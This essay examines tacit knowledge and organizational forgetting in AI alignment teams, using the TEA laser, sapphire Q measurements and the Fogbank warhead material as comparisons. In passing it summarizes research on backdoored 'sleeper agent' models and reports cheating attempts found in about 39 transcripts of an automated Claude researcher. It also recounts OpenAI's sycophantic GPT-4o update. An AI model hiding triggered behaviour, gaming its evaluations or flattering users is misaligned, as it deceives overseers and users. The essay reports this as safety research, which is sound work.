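# Tacit knowledge and organizational forgetting in AI alignment teams

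## What alignment teams know and how a team can forget it

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. Organizational forgetting is the loss, accidental or deliberate, of knowledge that an organization once had. An organization can lose tacit knowledge that only some of its members hold when those members leave. AI alignment teams, which are groups in companies, institutes or universities that research how to make AI systems act as people intend, face this risk because much of their skill consists of choices that their members never write up.

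One such choice is the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. In the Sleeper Agents paper of 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally until a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and reported that standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes an attempt to rebuild that setup as closely as possible. The researchers could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Hubinger's team had used, so they tried two. Whether later training removed the hidden behaviour depended on the optimizer, among other choices. The researchers do not claim that the original result is wrong, and their copy differed in other ways too, including the underlying model. Hubinger's team presumably knows which optimizer it used and could say so in one sentence, but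 a reader of the paper would have had little reason to ask.

Alignment teams spend much of their day on experiments like this one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes typical tasks in its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. Researchers test the team's own safety techniques by training language models to subvert them. They also run experiments in which several models debate, and they build tools for measuring jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), write scripts that generate test questions, and help with papers. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe a similar mix at Google DeepMind, with a growing share of the effort going into Google's production systems. The team has not yet published most of its recent work on debate between models, or most of its work on mitigations for severe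 risks.

AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, now do some of the hands-on work in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, reports an experiment in which Claude repeatedly searched the literature, proposed methods, trained models and tested them for ten kinds of alignment failure. People chose the benchmarks, ruled out any method that hurt a model's general abilities, and forbade Claude to copy its own alignment directly into the model it was training. They also had a second Claude model check about 1,600 transcripts for cheating, and it found attempts in 39. People still decided what to measure and what to distrust, and those decisions are the part of research that people find hardest to explain to each other.

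### Knowledge that resists writing

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave tacit knowledge its usual formula in 1966: "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) retells his example of a familiar face, which we can pick out among a thousand, usually without being able to say how. The police Identikit lets a witness assemble a likeness from drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, but only because the witness can already match each drawn feature against the remembered whole, and nobody has put that matching into words. Polanyi also gave an example in which words do harm, that of a pianist who falters when he starts attending to his fingers.

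Something close to the face example happened at OpenAI in April 2025. The company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the automated tests generally looked good before launch, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. They could tell that something had changed but not what it was. OpenAI went with the favourable results, finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. It later concluded that it should have given the testers' impressions more weight. That is probably right, but the account was written with hindsight and leaves out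 how often testers had the same feeling about updates that turned out fine.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science who had studied physicists trying to copy one another's lasers, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it stays untold. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could tell but doesn't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, have never been asked, or don't realize that the listener lacks it. The missing optimizer is an example of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like a cyclist's balance. Collective tacit knowledge is in a community's practices, and newcomers pick it up by working among people who already have it.

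Collins and Evans use a stricter definition in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, where scientists can gain tacit knowledge only through social interaction. An optimizer setting could be emailed, so it would hardly count as tacit by that definition. The broader usage suits the study of forgetting better, because a team can lose an unwritten setting even if someone could have written it down.

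Of these kinds of tacit knowledge, somatic knowledge matters least in work done on computers. Collins and Evans place it in building and handling experimental equipment, and an alignment researcher's equipment is mostly code on rented or company machines. The trained ear of the OpenAI testers is perhaps the nearest thing to it.

Relational knowledge matters a great deal. A training run involves dozens of settings, each chosen for a reason, and a paper has room to explain only a few. *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes software to help colleagues share such knowledge, draws on earlier management research to argue that most of it goes unshared unintentionally. People are too busy to explain what they know, and technical or remote workplaces offer few of the casual conversations through which they used to share it. The software's designers have an interest in the problem being large, but their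 explanation fits a field where people work in a hurry. People also conceal knowledge deliberately, and competing companies have an obvious motive to do so.

Collective knowledge matters most where results conflict. Collins and Evans argue that in novel research, scientists can choose between conflicting results only by judging the experimenters' competence. That may be too strong for a field where people can share code and rerun it, but the Sleeper Agents work shows the difficulty. Several groups had tried to build models with equally persistent hidden behaviour and failed, using smaller models and less training than the original. They may have found a real limit of the effect, or they may have got the setup wrong. Someone who has trained many such models will have a view on which it was, but will have trouble explaining all the reasons for it.

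Most organizations try to remedy this through codification, which means turning know-how into text, code, data or procedures that others can use without its author. Scholars disagree about how far codification can go. Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi, whose 1995 book shaped the management literature, treated tacit and explicit knowledge as two kinds of content that people can convert into each other. Haridimos Tsoukas objected to treating tacit knowledge as content waiting to be converted. Chuma and colleagues suggest that each side is right about different cases, since some tacit knowledge comes out as soon as somebody asks a new question, and some disappears when its holder tries to spell it out, as with the pianist. They argue by analogy with a type of computer memory that they are developing, so their argument proves little about people. The distinction is still useful, because a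 team can recover a forgotten setting by asking the right person in time but cannot recover the testers' ear that way.

Written instructions can also fall short when they are complete. In 2023 Anthropic published a study of sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into separate features that a person may be able to interpret. *Open source replication and commentary* describes a replication in which about 60% of the features almost never became active, compared with 7% in the original, where another 4% were entirely dead. The replicator was unsure why, but had used a simpler method of resetting idle features than the one in Anthropic's paper. If that was the cause, the replicator had the instructions but didn't know that this step was unsafe to simplify.

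### Organizational memory and organizational forgetting

Organizational memory is what an organization retains, in its people, routines, records, tools and structure. The standard account of where it sits comes from the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, who in 1991 listed five stores inside an organization and one outside it:

- individuals, with what they remember and the notes they keep;
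- culture, the shared ways of seeing and talking that members teach to newcomers;
- transformations, the procedures that turn inputs into outputs;
- structure, the roles and what people expect of whoever fills them;
- ecology, the physical layout of the workplace;
- external archives, which include former employees and other outsiders who hold information about the organization's past.

An alignment team has all of these. Its training and evaluation pipelines are transformations, and its sense of what counts as a convincing control experiment belongs to culture. The external archive deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it includes, for a while, researchers who have left on good terms. A former colleague may still answer a message about an odd setting, though a new employer's confidentiality rules may limit what they can say.

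Memory of this kind can fail in several ways, some of them intended. *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that a company wastes money when it has to reinvent or buy back something it once knew, but that it often has to drop old knowledge before it can change. Pablo Martin de Holan and Nelson Phillips, who developed this line of research, classified forgetting by whether it is accidental or deliberate, and by whether the knowledge lost is established or too new to have settled into the organization's routines. The table shows the four resulting types, with an alignment example of each.

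| | New knowledge | Established knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Failure to capture: OpenAI's research on emotional reliance had not reached its release checks | Memory decay: the last person who understands an old test suite leaves (hypothetical) |
| Deliberate | Avoiding bad habits: OpenAI withdraws its GPT-4o update | Unlearning: Google DeepMind's team moves most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders |

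Some of the examples fit better than others. Before the sycophancy episode, OpenAI already had researchers working on mirroring and on users' emotional reliance on models, but it had no release test for sycophancy and had not yet made that research part of its release process. The researchers still had their knowledge, but the company had failed to turn it into routine. New knowledge is most easily lost at this stage, because a single resignation can remove it before anyone else has taken it up. The withdrawal of the update fits better. OpenAI had combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, found the combination harmful, and went back to an earlier version of the model.

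Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what a model's internal computations represent and do, had focused on sparse autoencoders. Shah and Farquhar report that the team applied them to a variety of practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. This is unlearning in the sense of a changed priority. The team still has the skill, and has since released a new set of such tools for outside researchers. A deliberate shift like this could become an accidental loss over some years if the people who know the method's quirks move on and nobody replaces them.

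The table's example of memory decay, the accidental loss of established knowledge, is invented because no alignment team seems to have published a real one. A team has little incentive to announce that it can no longer do something, and may not know it. Memory decay is also what most people have in mind when they worry about people leaving a team.

### When a departure becomes a loss

A person can leave a team, the team can lose the ability to do something, and the whole field can lose that ability. These events can happen separately, but people often conflate them when they speak of "losing knowledge" after someone resigns.

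If two people on a team can debug the same training setup and one leaves, the team keeps the ability, at least until the other leaves too. A team can also lose an ability without anyone leaving, if it goes unused for long enough. When people do leave, another team may gain their expertise. *Pathways to AGI* (2026), a preprint on how people move between AI companies, argues that safety-oriented researchers who left OpenAI have tended to go to Anthropic or to new ventures, and that their discoveries there will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models. On that account, the field keeps the expertise, but OpenAI, which has a very large number of users, goes without it.

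A team can lack knowledge that others in its field already have. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) gives an example from supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example prompts and answers. Researchers who build "model organisms", models with deliberately implanted bad behaviour for study, had learned that fine-tuning a model on text written by a different model can damage its abilities. This lesson was in print, and nobody had resigned or hidden anything, but the developers of a separate project, which trained a model to follow a written specification, had not reported any tests of general ability. When de la Fuente and Conmy checked for the problem there, the trained model did worse on a set of hard science questions. Mixing in the model's own answers to ordinary instructions from the start recovered most of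 the loss and kept the intended behaviour, whereas adding them only afterwards weakened that behaviour.

Loss to the whole field is the rarest kind and the hardest to reverse. It happens only when nobody has published the knowledge in usable form and every holder (a person who knows it well enough to use it unaided) has stopped using it or forgotten it.

Whether a departure leads to any of this depends on the kind of know-how involved. Alignment expertise includes at least three forms: experimental judgement, knowledge of which approaches failed and why, and command of the team's internal tools. Researchers often call experimental judgement "research taste", which *My research process* defines as the intuitions and judgements that guide good decisions throughout a project. Four questions help to assess how easily a team could lose each form.

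Alignment researchers often don't write down what they know, partly for a reason particular to their field. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and runs the Alignment Research Center, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that someone who expects transformative AI within two years may feel there is no time for "standing around writing". A researcher who believes the work is urgent may therefore leave less of it in a form others can use.

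How easily a team loses know-how depends on how many people hold it. If only one person does, the team loses it when that person resigns, falls ill or transfers. With three, the team has time to notice the first departure and train someone.

Researchers who leave for a new employer take their judgement with them, while their code normally stays. AI assistants may be changing what leaves and what stays. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (2026) argues that workers' expertise now accumulates in prompts, logs and stored skills, so that when an employee leaves, the employer keeps a working capability and the worker loses access to it. The paper offers a framework rather than a measurement, and it leaves open how much of a researcher's judgement such files contain. For example, a log of the experiment someone ran may contain nothing about the five others they considered and dropped.

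Worse judgement is harder for a team to notice than a broken tool, which somebody complains about the same day. The experiments still run and the plots still look reasonable, so the team may go on for months trusting results that its former colleague would have questioned.

That last difficulty may partly explain why no study appears to have measured how much know-how any alignment team has lost. The available evidence on such losses is general testimony. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) observes that research programmes depend on trust and institutional knowledge and that frequent departures can interrupt projects, which is plausible, but it gives no figures. The case for worrying about alignment teams therefore rests on documented examples from the field and on evidence from other fields. Most of the alignment examples involve knowledge that failed to spread rather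 than knowledge that was lost. In other fields, researchers have seen written accounts fail to convey know-how and have measured how fast organizations lose it.

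## Why written accounts were not enough: lasers, sapphire and nuclear weapons

Much of the evidence that people can fail to learn a technique from a written account comes from physics laboratories. Physicists who copy a device soon find out whether their copy works, so an observer can tell whether they have learned the technique. In 1971 Harry Collins began asking British physicists how they had learned to build a new type of laser, and he published the results in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974).

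### The TEA laser

TEA stands for "transversely excited atmospheric". This kind of gas laser needs an electrical discharge to pump energy into its gas. In the late 1960s many laboratories hoped to get more power by raising the gas pressure, but above a few torr (a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure) the discharge usually collapses into an arc, like a small lightning bolt, instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided arcs by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It also ran the discharge across the laser's axis, which kept the voltage manageable. Origin had a working carbon dioxide laser of this type in early 1968 but announced it only in 1970, after two years of official secrecy. By then no other laboratory had got past about half an atmosphere.

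The laser was fairly small and inexpensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days. A later version, in which a preliminary discharge triggered the main one, might take several weeks because some of its parts needed complex machining.

Collins found his laboratories in the summer of 1971 by asking each one who else was building the laser. To check that he had not missed an isolated group, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in Britain, looked through applications for research grants and searched for papers that cited the original work. The questionnaire turned up three laboratories, the grant applications four and the citations one, all of which were already on his list. His final list was a defence laboratory that he calls Grimbledon, another government laboratory and five university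 departments. He interviewed people at each, and later at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. He counted a transfer as successful when the laboratory's own laser worked.

By then physicists had plenty to read about the laser. *New Scientist* ran a short item in January 1970, and a formal paper from Origin followed in June, which about thirteen papers a quarter went on to cite. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and several people had tried. Laboratories learned to build one by telephoning, visiting or exchanging staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins charted involved somebody moving for a long period, for example as a visiting fellow or a student on placement.

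Secrecy is part of the reason written accounts were not enough. A physicist at Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that its authors have done the work, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. The British universities saw each other as rivals. A common tactic was to answer a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, so visitors learned only what they knew to ask about. When Collins told laboratories about others working on the same problem, they made no new contacts. Grimbledon did help the others, apparently because it was so far ahead that it had little to fear from them.

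Helping also took up the helpers' time. Grimbledon became harder to reach as enquiries piled up, and one of the laser's inventors said that invitations to speak had halted his development work for a year, during which he travelled 86,000 miles.

Laboratories often saw a working laser on an open and friendly visit, failed to build one and had to visit or telephone again. Secrecy cannot account for these failures. Collins argues that they were inevitable because the laboratories with working lasers did not themselves know which features mattered. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. A British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

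One example shows how such failures came about. A physicist at Origin noticed, only because of his earlier experience, that another laboratory's laser depended on the inductance of its transformer (how strongly the transformer opposes a change in current). At the time, people thought the inductance was insignificant, so a visitor copying that laser would have had no reason to match it.

The other detail concerns the electrodes of one version of the laser. The source laboratory supplied equations for their shape, called a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had shaped them roughly with templates and a file, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The struggling laboratory had the equations but did not know how far it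 could safely depart from the shape they described. Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by collaborating with others.

All the laboratories that passed the technique on had built a working laser themselves. People twice told Collins that they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Two anecdotes are thin evidence, but the finding matters for any team that asks a departing member to brief a colleague. If the colleague never does the work, the team may lose the tacit knowledge even though the colleague knows all the particulars.

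Collins admits that the case probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so physicists had not learned its tricks as students, and much of the skill was visible in the apparatus. He also had no comparison group. Laboratories that could visit Grimbledon had little reason to keep working from the literature, and we don't know how many would have succeeded that way.

### Measuring sapphire

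Collins later studied a case in which physicists in Moscow and Glasgow were trying to help each other. He described it in a working paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), and then in a longer journal article with the same title (Collins, 2001).

The quality factor, or Q, of a solid measures how slowly it stops ringing after someone strikes it. If an object vibrates *f* times a second and the size of its vibrations falls to about 37% of the starting value in τ seconds, then Q = π*f*τ. The sapphire crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 4 × 10⁸ means a τ of about 53 minutes, and a Q of 5 × 10⁷ means a τ of less than 7 minutes. Physicists cared about the difference because they were choosing a material for the mirrors of new gravitational wave detectors, and a mirror with a higher Q adds less noise to the signal.

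For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported quality factors (Q) of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian result. Others could not rule out that the team had special crystals from military research, and the Russians did nothing to clarify this. There was still good reason to believe the result, because a ringing crystal can lose energy in many ways that make its Q look too low, while hardly anything can accidentally feed it energy at exactly the right frequency.

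To measure Q, the experimenters hang a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamp the ends of the loop above it and pump the air out of the chamber. They set the crystal ringing with an electric field, switch the field off and use a laser to track how the vibration dies away. Energy can escape into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, or through friction where the thread touches the crystal, and the experimenters need skill to keep all these losses small at once.

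Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he believed to be good, but the Glasgow physicists tried it in twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was worse than he had said.

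Collins remarks that in paranormal research, people would take such a sequence almost as disproof. The Glasgow physicists went on trusting Checkhov because they had watched him work. When he predicted that a change to the apparatus would make things worse, it did. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire. In mid-June, after a 90-hour week in the laboratory, the group measured a Q above 10⁸. They got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, and one of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

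Some of what they learned from Checkhov would fit in a few sentences. They had been pumping out air for about two and a half hours before each run. He pumped for half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the final measurement. They had used long suspensions, like those in a full-scale detector, but he made his as short as he could so that the thread was less likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy. Both changes saved time, which mattered because the measurement depended on trial and error over many runs. He also replaced their steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk. The Russians knew that tungsten wire gave even better results, but it needed exactly the right amount of polishing and very careful clamping, so they saved it for the end.

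Other lessons were harder to put on paper. The thread needed a little grease where it touched the crystal. A book by the Moscow team mentioned pork fat, but nobody could specify the right amount. A Glasgow physicist judged it from the look of the band of grease the thread left on the crystal. Instead of using pork fat, Checkhov sometimes drew the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin, so they began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease was on which thread.

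The group's leader thought patience was the most important lesson. His group had been tempted to accept a low figure when several runs in a morning produced it, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days before he believed such a result.

Personal contact was not the only way to succeed. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had matched the Russian result independently, using a tungsten suspension. The Glasgow group gained Checkhov's know-how but also used a different crystal and spent another week in intense effort, so we cannot tell from this one case how much each contributed. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge caused at least some of the delay. The later measurement at Stanford is the best sign that the Glasgow group had acquired a skill it could use elsewhere.

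### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on by working together. The table gives an example of each, from the two studies and from everyday life.

| Kind | Why it stays untold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The holder keeps it back, or a journal has no room for it | Physicists let a visitor see their laser but not how they damaged mirrors with it |
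| Mismatched salience | Each side attends to different variables, so one doesn't think to mention it and the other doesn't think to ask | The length of the thread that holds the crystal |
| Ostensive | People can show it, but cannot convey it in words, diagrams or photographs | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognized | The holder does something important without realizing that it matters | Features of the varnish that Stradivari passed on to his apprentices |
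| Uncognized or uncognizable | People can do it without knowing how they do it | Forming acceptable sentences in one's native language |

The violin example is from Collins's working paper. The kinds overlap. The length of the thread could also count as concealed knowledge, and greasing the thread involves three kinds at once. Most of the kinds fit what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge, while the last comes closest to what he called collective tacit knowledge.

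A team can keep or lose knowledge without ever knowing it had it. A newcomer who works beside an experienced colleague may copy a useful habit without either of them noticing. If the colleague leaves before the newcomer arrives, the habit can be lost unnoticed, because even an honest and thorough handover would not mention a habit that nobody had recognized.

Collins also describes four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. Contact between people reveals details that were concealed or overlooked, as well as details that can be shown in person. Better science can identify unrecognized knowledge so that people can write it down. An ability can also spread through a community while remaining tacit, until many people have it but none can explain it. Finally, someone can package the procedure in equipment that users only have to switch on, and Collins thought sapphire measurement was heading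 that way.

If an organization later stops doing the work, what remains depends on which of these routes it used. Better science leaves something in writing. Packaging leaves a machine, although fewer people then need to learn to do what the machine does. An ability that has spread only by contact remains just in the people who have it.

### When practice stops

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge. If design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, they argue, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. A later programme would have to partly reinvent them rather than simply copy them.

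They explained the idea in The Independent with a story from the wartime Manhattan Project. Its physicists at first expected that producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard, but that turning either into a bomb would not. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, had advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because the work would be too easy. Los Alamos ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

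Nuclear physics alone was not enough to build the first bomb, but people rebuilding the skill after a long break would also have whatever documents survived and would know that a bomb can work. Knowing that it can work is a considerable advantage. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers told Collins that starting one takes so much patience that nobody would believe in it without knowing it could be done.

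Scholars of disarmament have since treated this kind of forgetting as a goal. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament harder to reverse, along with the loss of the materials, skills and institutions that sustain a weapons complex.

No country has fully tested the argument, but the United States came close with one material. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a submarine-launched warhead. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. The government later dismantled the production facilities, except for a pilot plant that could make small test batches. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the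 US Government Accountability Office, found that the NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make it, because it had kept few records of the process and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

The NNSA had recognized this danger from the start. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which would allow two years to relearn the process. In the meantime it would practise at the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. It had also concluded, in a review of its work on another warhead, that assumptions like "we did it before so we can do it again" are often wrong.

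The NNSA carried out the plan badly. It used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then ran out of money for it after moving funds to other warheads. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning, and the agency developed a substitute only late in the program. The first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008, and the NNSA spent $69 million on the production problems. GAO concluded that better management might have avoided the delay and the extra cost, so some of the $69 million may be due to poor management rather than lost knowledge.

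The chemistry also caused difficulties. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, engineers had a tentative process for making Fogbank by March 2007, but the material had problems in its final tests. That September, the NNSA made Fogbank a top priority under the label "Code Blue", and engineers took about another year to develop a workable process.

Los Alamos, which designed the W76's nuclear components, explained the technical failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret* quotes the article. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so the engineers reconstructed the process from historical records, in a new plant that met modern safety rules. Their Fogbank was purer than the original material, so it did not work properly.

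The old purification method had left behind some of one impurity, which subtly altered the material's structure. A later stage relied on that altered structure, although nobody had documented, tested or controlled it. The modern method removed more of the impurity. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the material needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the amount.

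Fogbank is therefore not a straightforward case of forgetting. Nobody in the 1980s had known that the impurity mattered, so retiring engineers could not have taken that knowledge with them. It was unrecognized knowledge in Collins's sense, except that it lay in the plant's purification method rather than in a person's habits, and it was lost when the method changed. Experienced staff might have shortened the search, since the original scientists had seen similar production failures, but they could not simply have supplied the answer.

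Both sides in the debate over nuclear weapons used the episode. Advocates of new warheads had cited lost knowledge as a reason not to keep refurbishing old ones. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, which looks forward to eventual disarmament, argues that recovering Fogbank only required putting some emphasis on the job. The NNSA, in answers on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, acknowledged that retirements had complicated the work but described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original. The agency's positive claims call for some caution. In February 2009 it announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished W76 into the stockpile, but in June *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2009) reported that the Navy had apparently not received any.

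### Is tacit knowledge only expensive to write down?

In 2000 the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that much of what people call tacit knowledge could be written down, but at a high cost. On that view, people leave it unwritten when writing it down would cost more than it is worth to them, and would write down more if the costs fell or the rewards rose.

Much of the knowledge in Collins's examples could have been written down. Checkhov could have advised Glasgow by letter to use a short thread and to leave the best vacuum for last, and a physicist could have published the fact that banister rail makes a good electrode. Even patience can be partly conveyed in writing. Collins proposes that authors report how many attempts a result first took and how many it takes them now that they have practice. In his invented example, the first success took around 165 runs over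 17 months and later ones took about seven runs each. A reader who knew those numbers would be less likely to give up after twenty runs. Collins also says that no uncognized knowledge seems to have passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because the two groups already shared the broad language of their science. Most of the obstacles between them were therefore of a kind that people can sometimes remove by explaining more, or at least by showing.

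In the laser study, Collins had made the stronger claim that all knowledge rests partly on rules that may be impossible in principle to write out. His example is the letter *x* in algebra. A list of the rules for using it correctly would have to cover handwriting and print, capitals and italics, and the difference between one equation and the next. The list would grow until it resembled a record of every past use of *x*, and it still would not determine how to use *x* the next time. This is a good argument that knowledge cannot be written down completely, but few organizations need it to be. A colleague who already knows algebra needs only the part that is new, as does a physicist who has built other lasers.

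A footnote in the same study reports that by 1974 one group had published unusually detailed instructions for building a TEA laser, with scale drawings, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and directions for making a tool to machine the electrodes. An American university laboratory decided to follow them, and began by telephoning the group to ask whether the tolerances were really correct. After the call, the laboratory switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite and decided to have an outside firm machine them. When Collins wrote, he did not yet know whether the laser worked. The instructions show that physicists could write down much more when they chose to, but the first people known to use them still wanted to talk to someone who had built the laser.

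The economists' reply is weakest where nobody knows what to write. The Fogbank engineers could have recorded the impurity in the manual only after a costly investigation into why the process worked, and while production ran smoothly they had no reason to start one. If the cost of that investigation counts as part of the cost of codification, the claim that tacit knowledge is merely expensive to write down becomes hard to refute and is little help in working out what a team can do before someone leaves.

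Know-how is not always lost when the people who hold it leave, because capable people can reinvent a technique and sometimes improve it. Engineers rebuilt the Fogbank process largely without the people who had run it, and they came to understand it better. The Australian sapphire result also supports this, as does the laser study, in which Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind Origin in building the later version of the laser. When people had trouble, though, a practised colleague could often have saved them months. They also could not tell in advance how long they would need, as the NNSA's two-year allowance for relearning shows.

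Recovery also depended on a test that everyone accepted. Laser builders could see whether their laser produced a beam, and the engineers knew their first Fogbank was wrong because it had problems in testing. Without such a test, scientists can fall into what Collins calls the experimenters' regress. They judge whether someone has done an experiment competently by whether it gives the right result, but they can learn the right result only from competent experiments. The researchers who rebuilt the Sleeper Agents setup, and found that the outcome depended on the optimizer, were closer to this regress than the laser builders were.

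Alignment teams have an advantage over the physicists because they can copy code exactly, including settings whose importance nobody has recognized. The advantage lasts only while they keep running the old code in much the same conditions. A team that rewrites its training code more cleanly may remove something the old results depended on, as the NNSA did when it improved its purification, and may have no test that would detect the loss.

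## How fast organizations forget, and how much of it is due to turnover

The NNSA discovered that it could no longer make Fogbank only when it needed more. Shipyards, factories and restaurants turn out similar products week after week, so researchers can track their know-how more closely through unit costs. If a shipyard's unit costs rise after a slow period, although its product and equipment are the same, it may have lost know-how. Researchers use such records to estimate a retention rate, λ (lambda), the share of an organization's accumulated experience that still counts one period later.

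### The learning curve

The estimates start from the learning curve, a pattern in which unit cost falls as an organization makes more units. The classic evidence is a 1936 paper by T. P. Wright, which showed that airframes cost less to build as cumulative output rose. Wright was careful not to call this a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, although the idea had been part of military procurement for at least a decade.

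Costs on the curve fall by the same proportion each time cumulative output doubles. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, describes an 80% curve for aircraft, on which the eighth plane takes 80% as much labour as the fourth and the hundredth takes 80% as much as the fiftieth. As a formula:

c = a × N^(−b)

Here c is the cost of the latest unit, N is the number of units the organization has made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply costs fall. Doubling N multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). On an 80% curve that factor is 0.8, so b is about 0.32. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64 and the eighth about $51.

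New machinery can also produce a falling curve, so economists look for cases without any. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per worker-hour rose about 2% a year for 15 years with no new investment. Learning took place at Horndal, but the curve doesn't show whether it was in the workers, the managers or the way they had arranged the work.

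The formula also leaves no room for forgetting. Cumulative output, N, can never fall, so productivity can only rise, as López and Suñé point out in *Turnover-induced Forgetting*. Under the formula, a shipyard that closed for ten years would reopen as efficient as on the day it shut. Argote (2013), in *Organizational Forgetting*, gives reasons to doubt this: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay.

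### Adding forgetting to the curve

To allow for forgetting, researchers replace cumulative output with a stock of experience that can shrink:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

c(t) = a × K(t)^(−b)

K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of period t, and q(t−1) is the number of units the organization made in the previous period. The retention rate λ lies between 0 and 1. The cost c(t) now depends on K instead of N, while a and b have the same meaning as before. The formula becomes the ordinary learning curve when λ is 1, because no experience is lost, and only the last period's output counts when λ is 0.

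Suppose a shipyard has 100 ships' worth of experience, keeps 75% of it each month and now builds 10 ships a month. Its stock of experience falls to 0.75 × 100 + 10 = 85 after one month and about 74 after two. It keeps falling towards 40, where each month's new experience just replaces what is lost. In general this level is q/(1−λ), where q is monthly output and λ is the fraction of experience kept each month. On an 80% learning curve, the yard's cost per ship ends up about 34% higher than when it started, even though its total output has kept growing.

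Retention rates are easier to compare as half-lives. A half-life is the time an organization that produced nothing would take to lose half its stock, and it equals ln 0.5 / ln λ periods. Losing half the stock undoes one doubling of experience, so on an 80% curve, unit cost rises by 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25).

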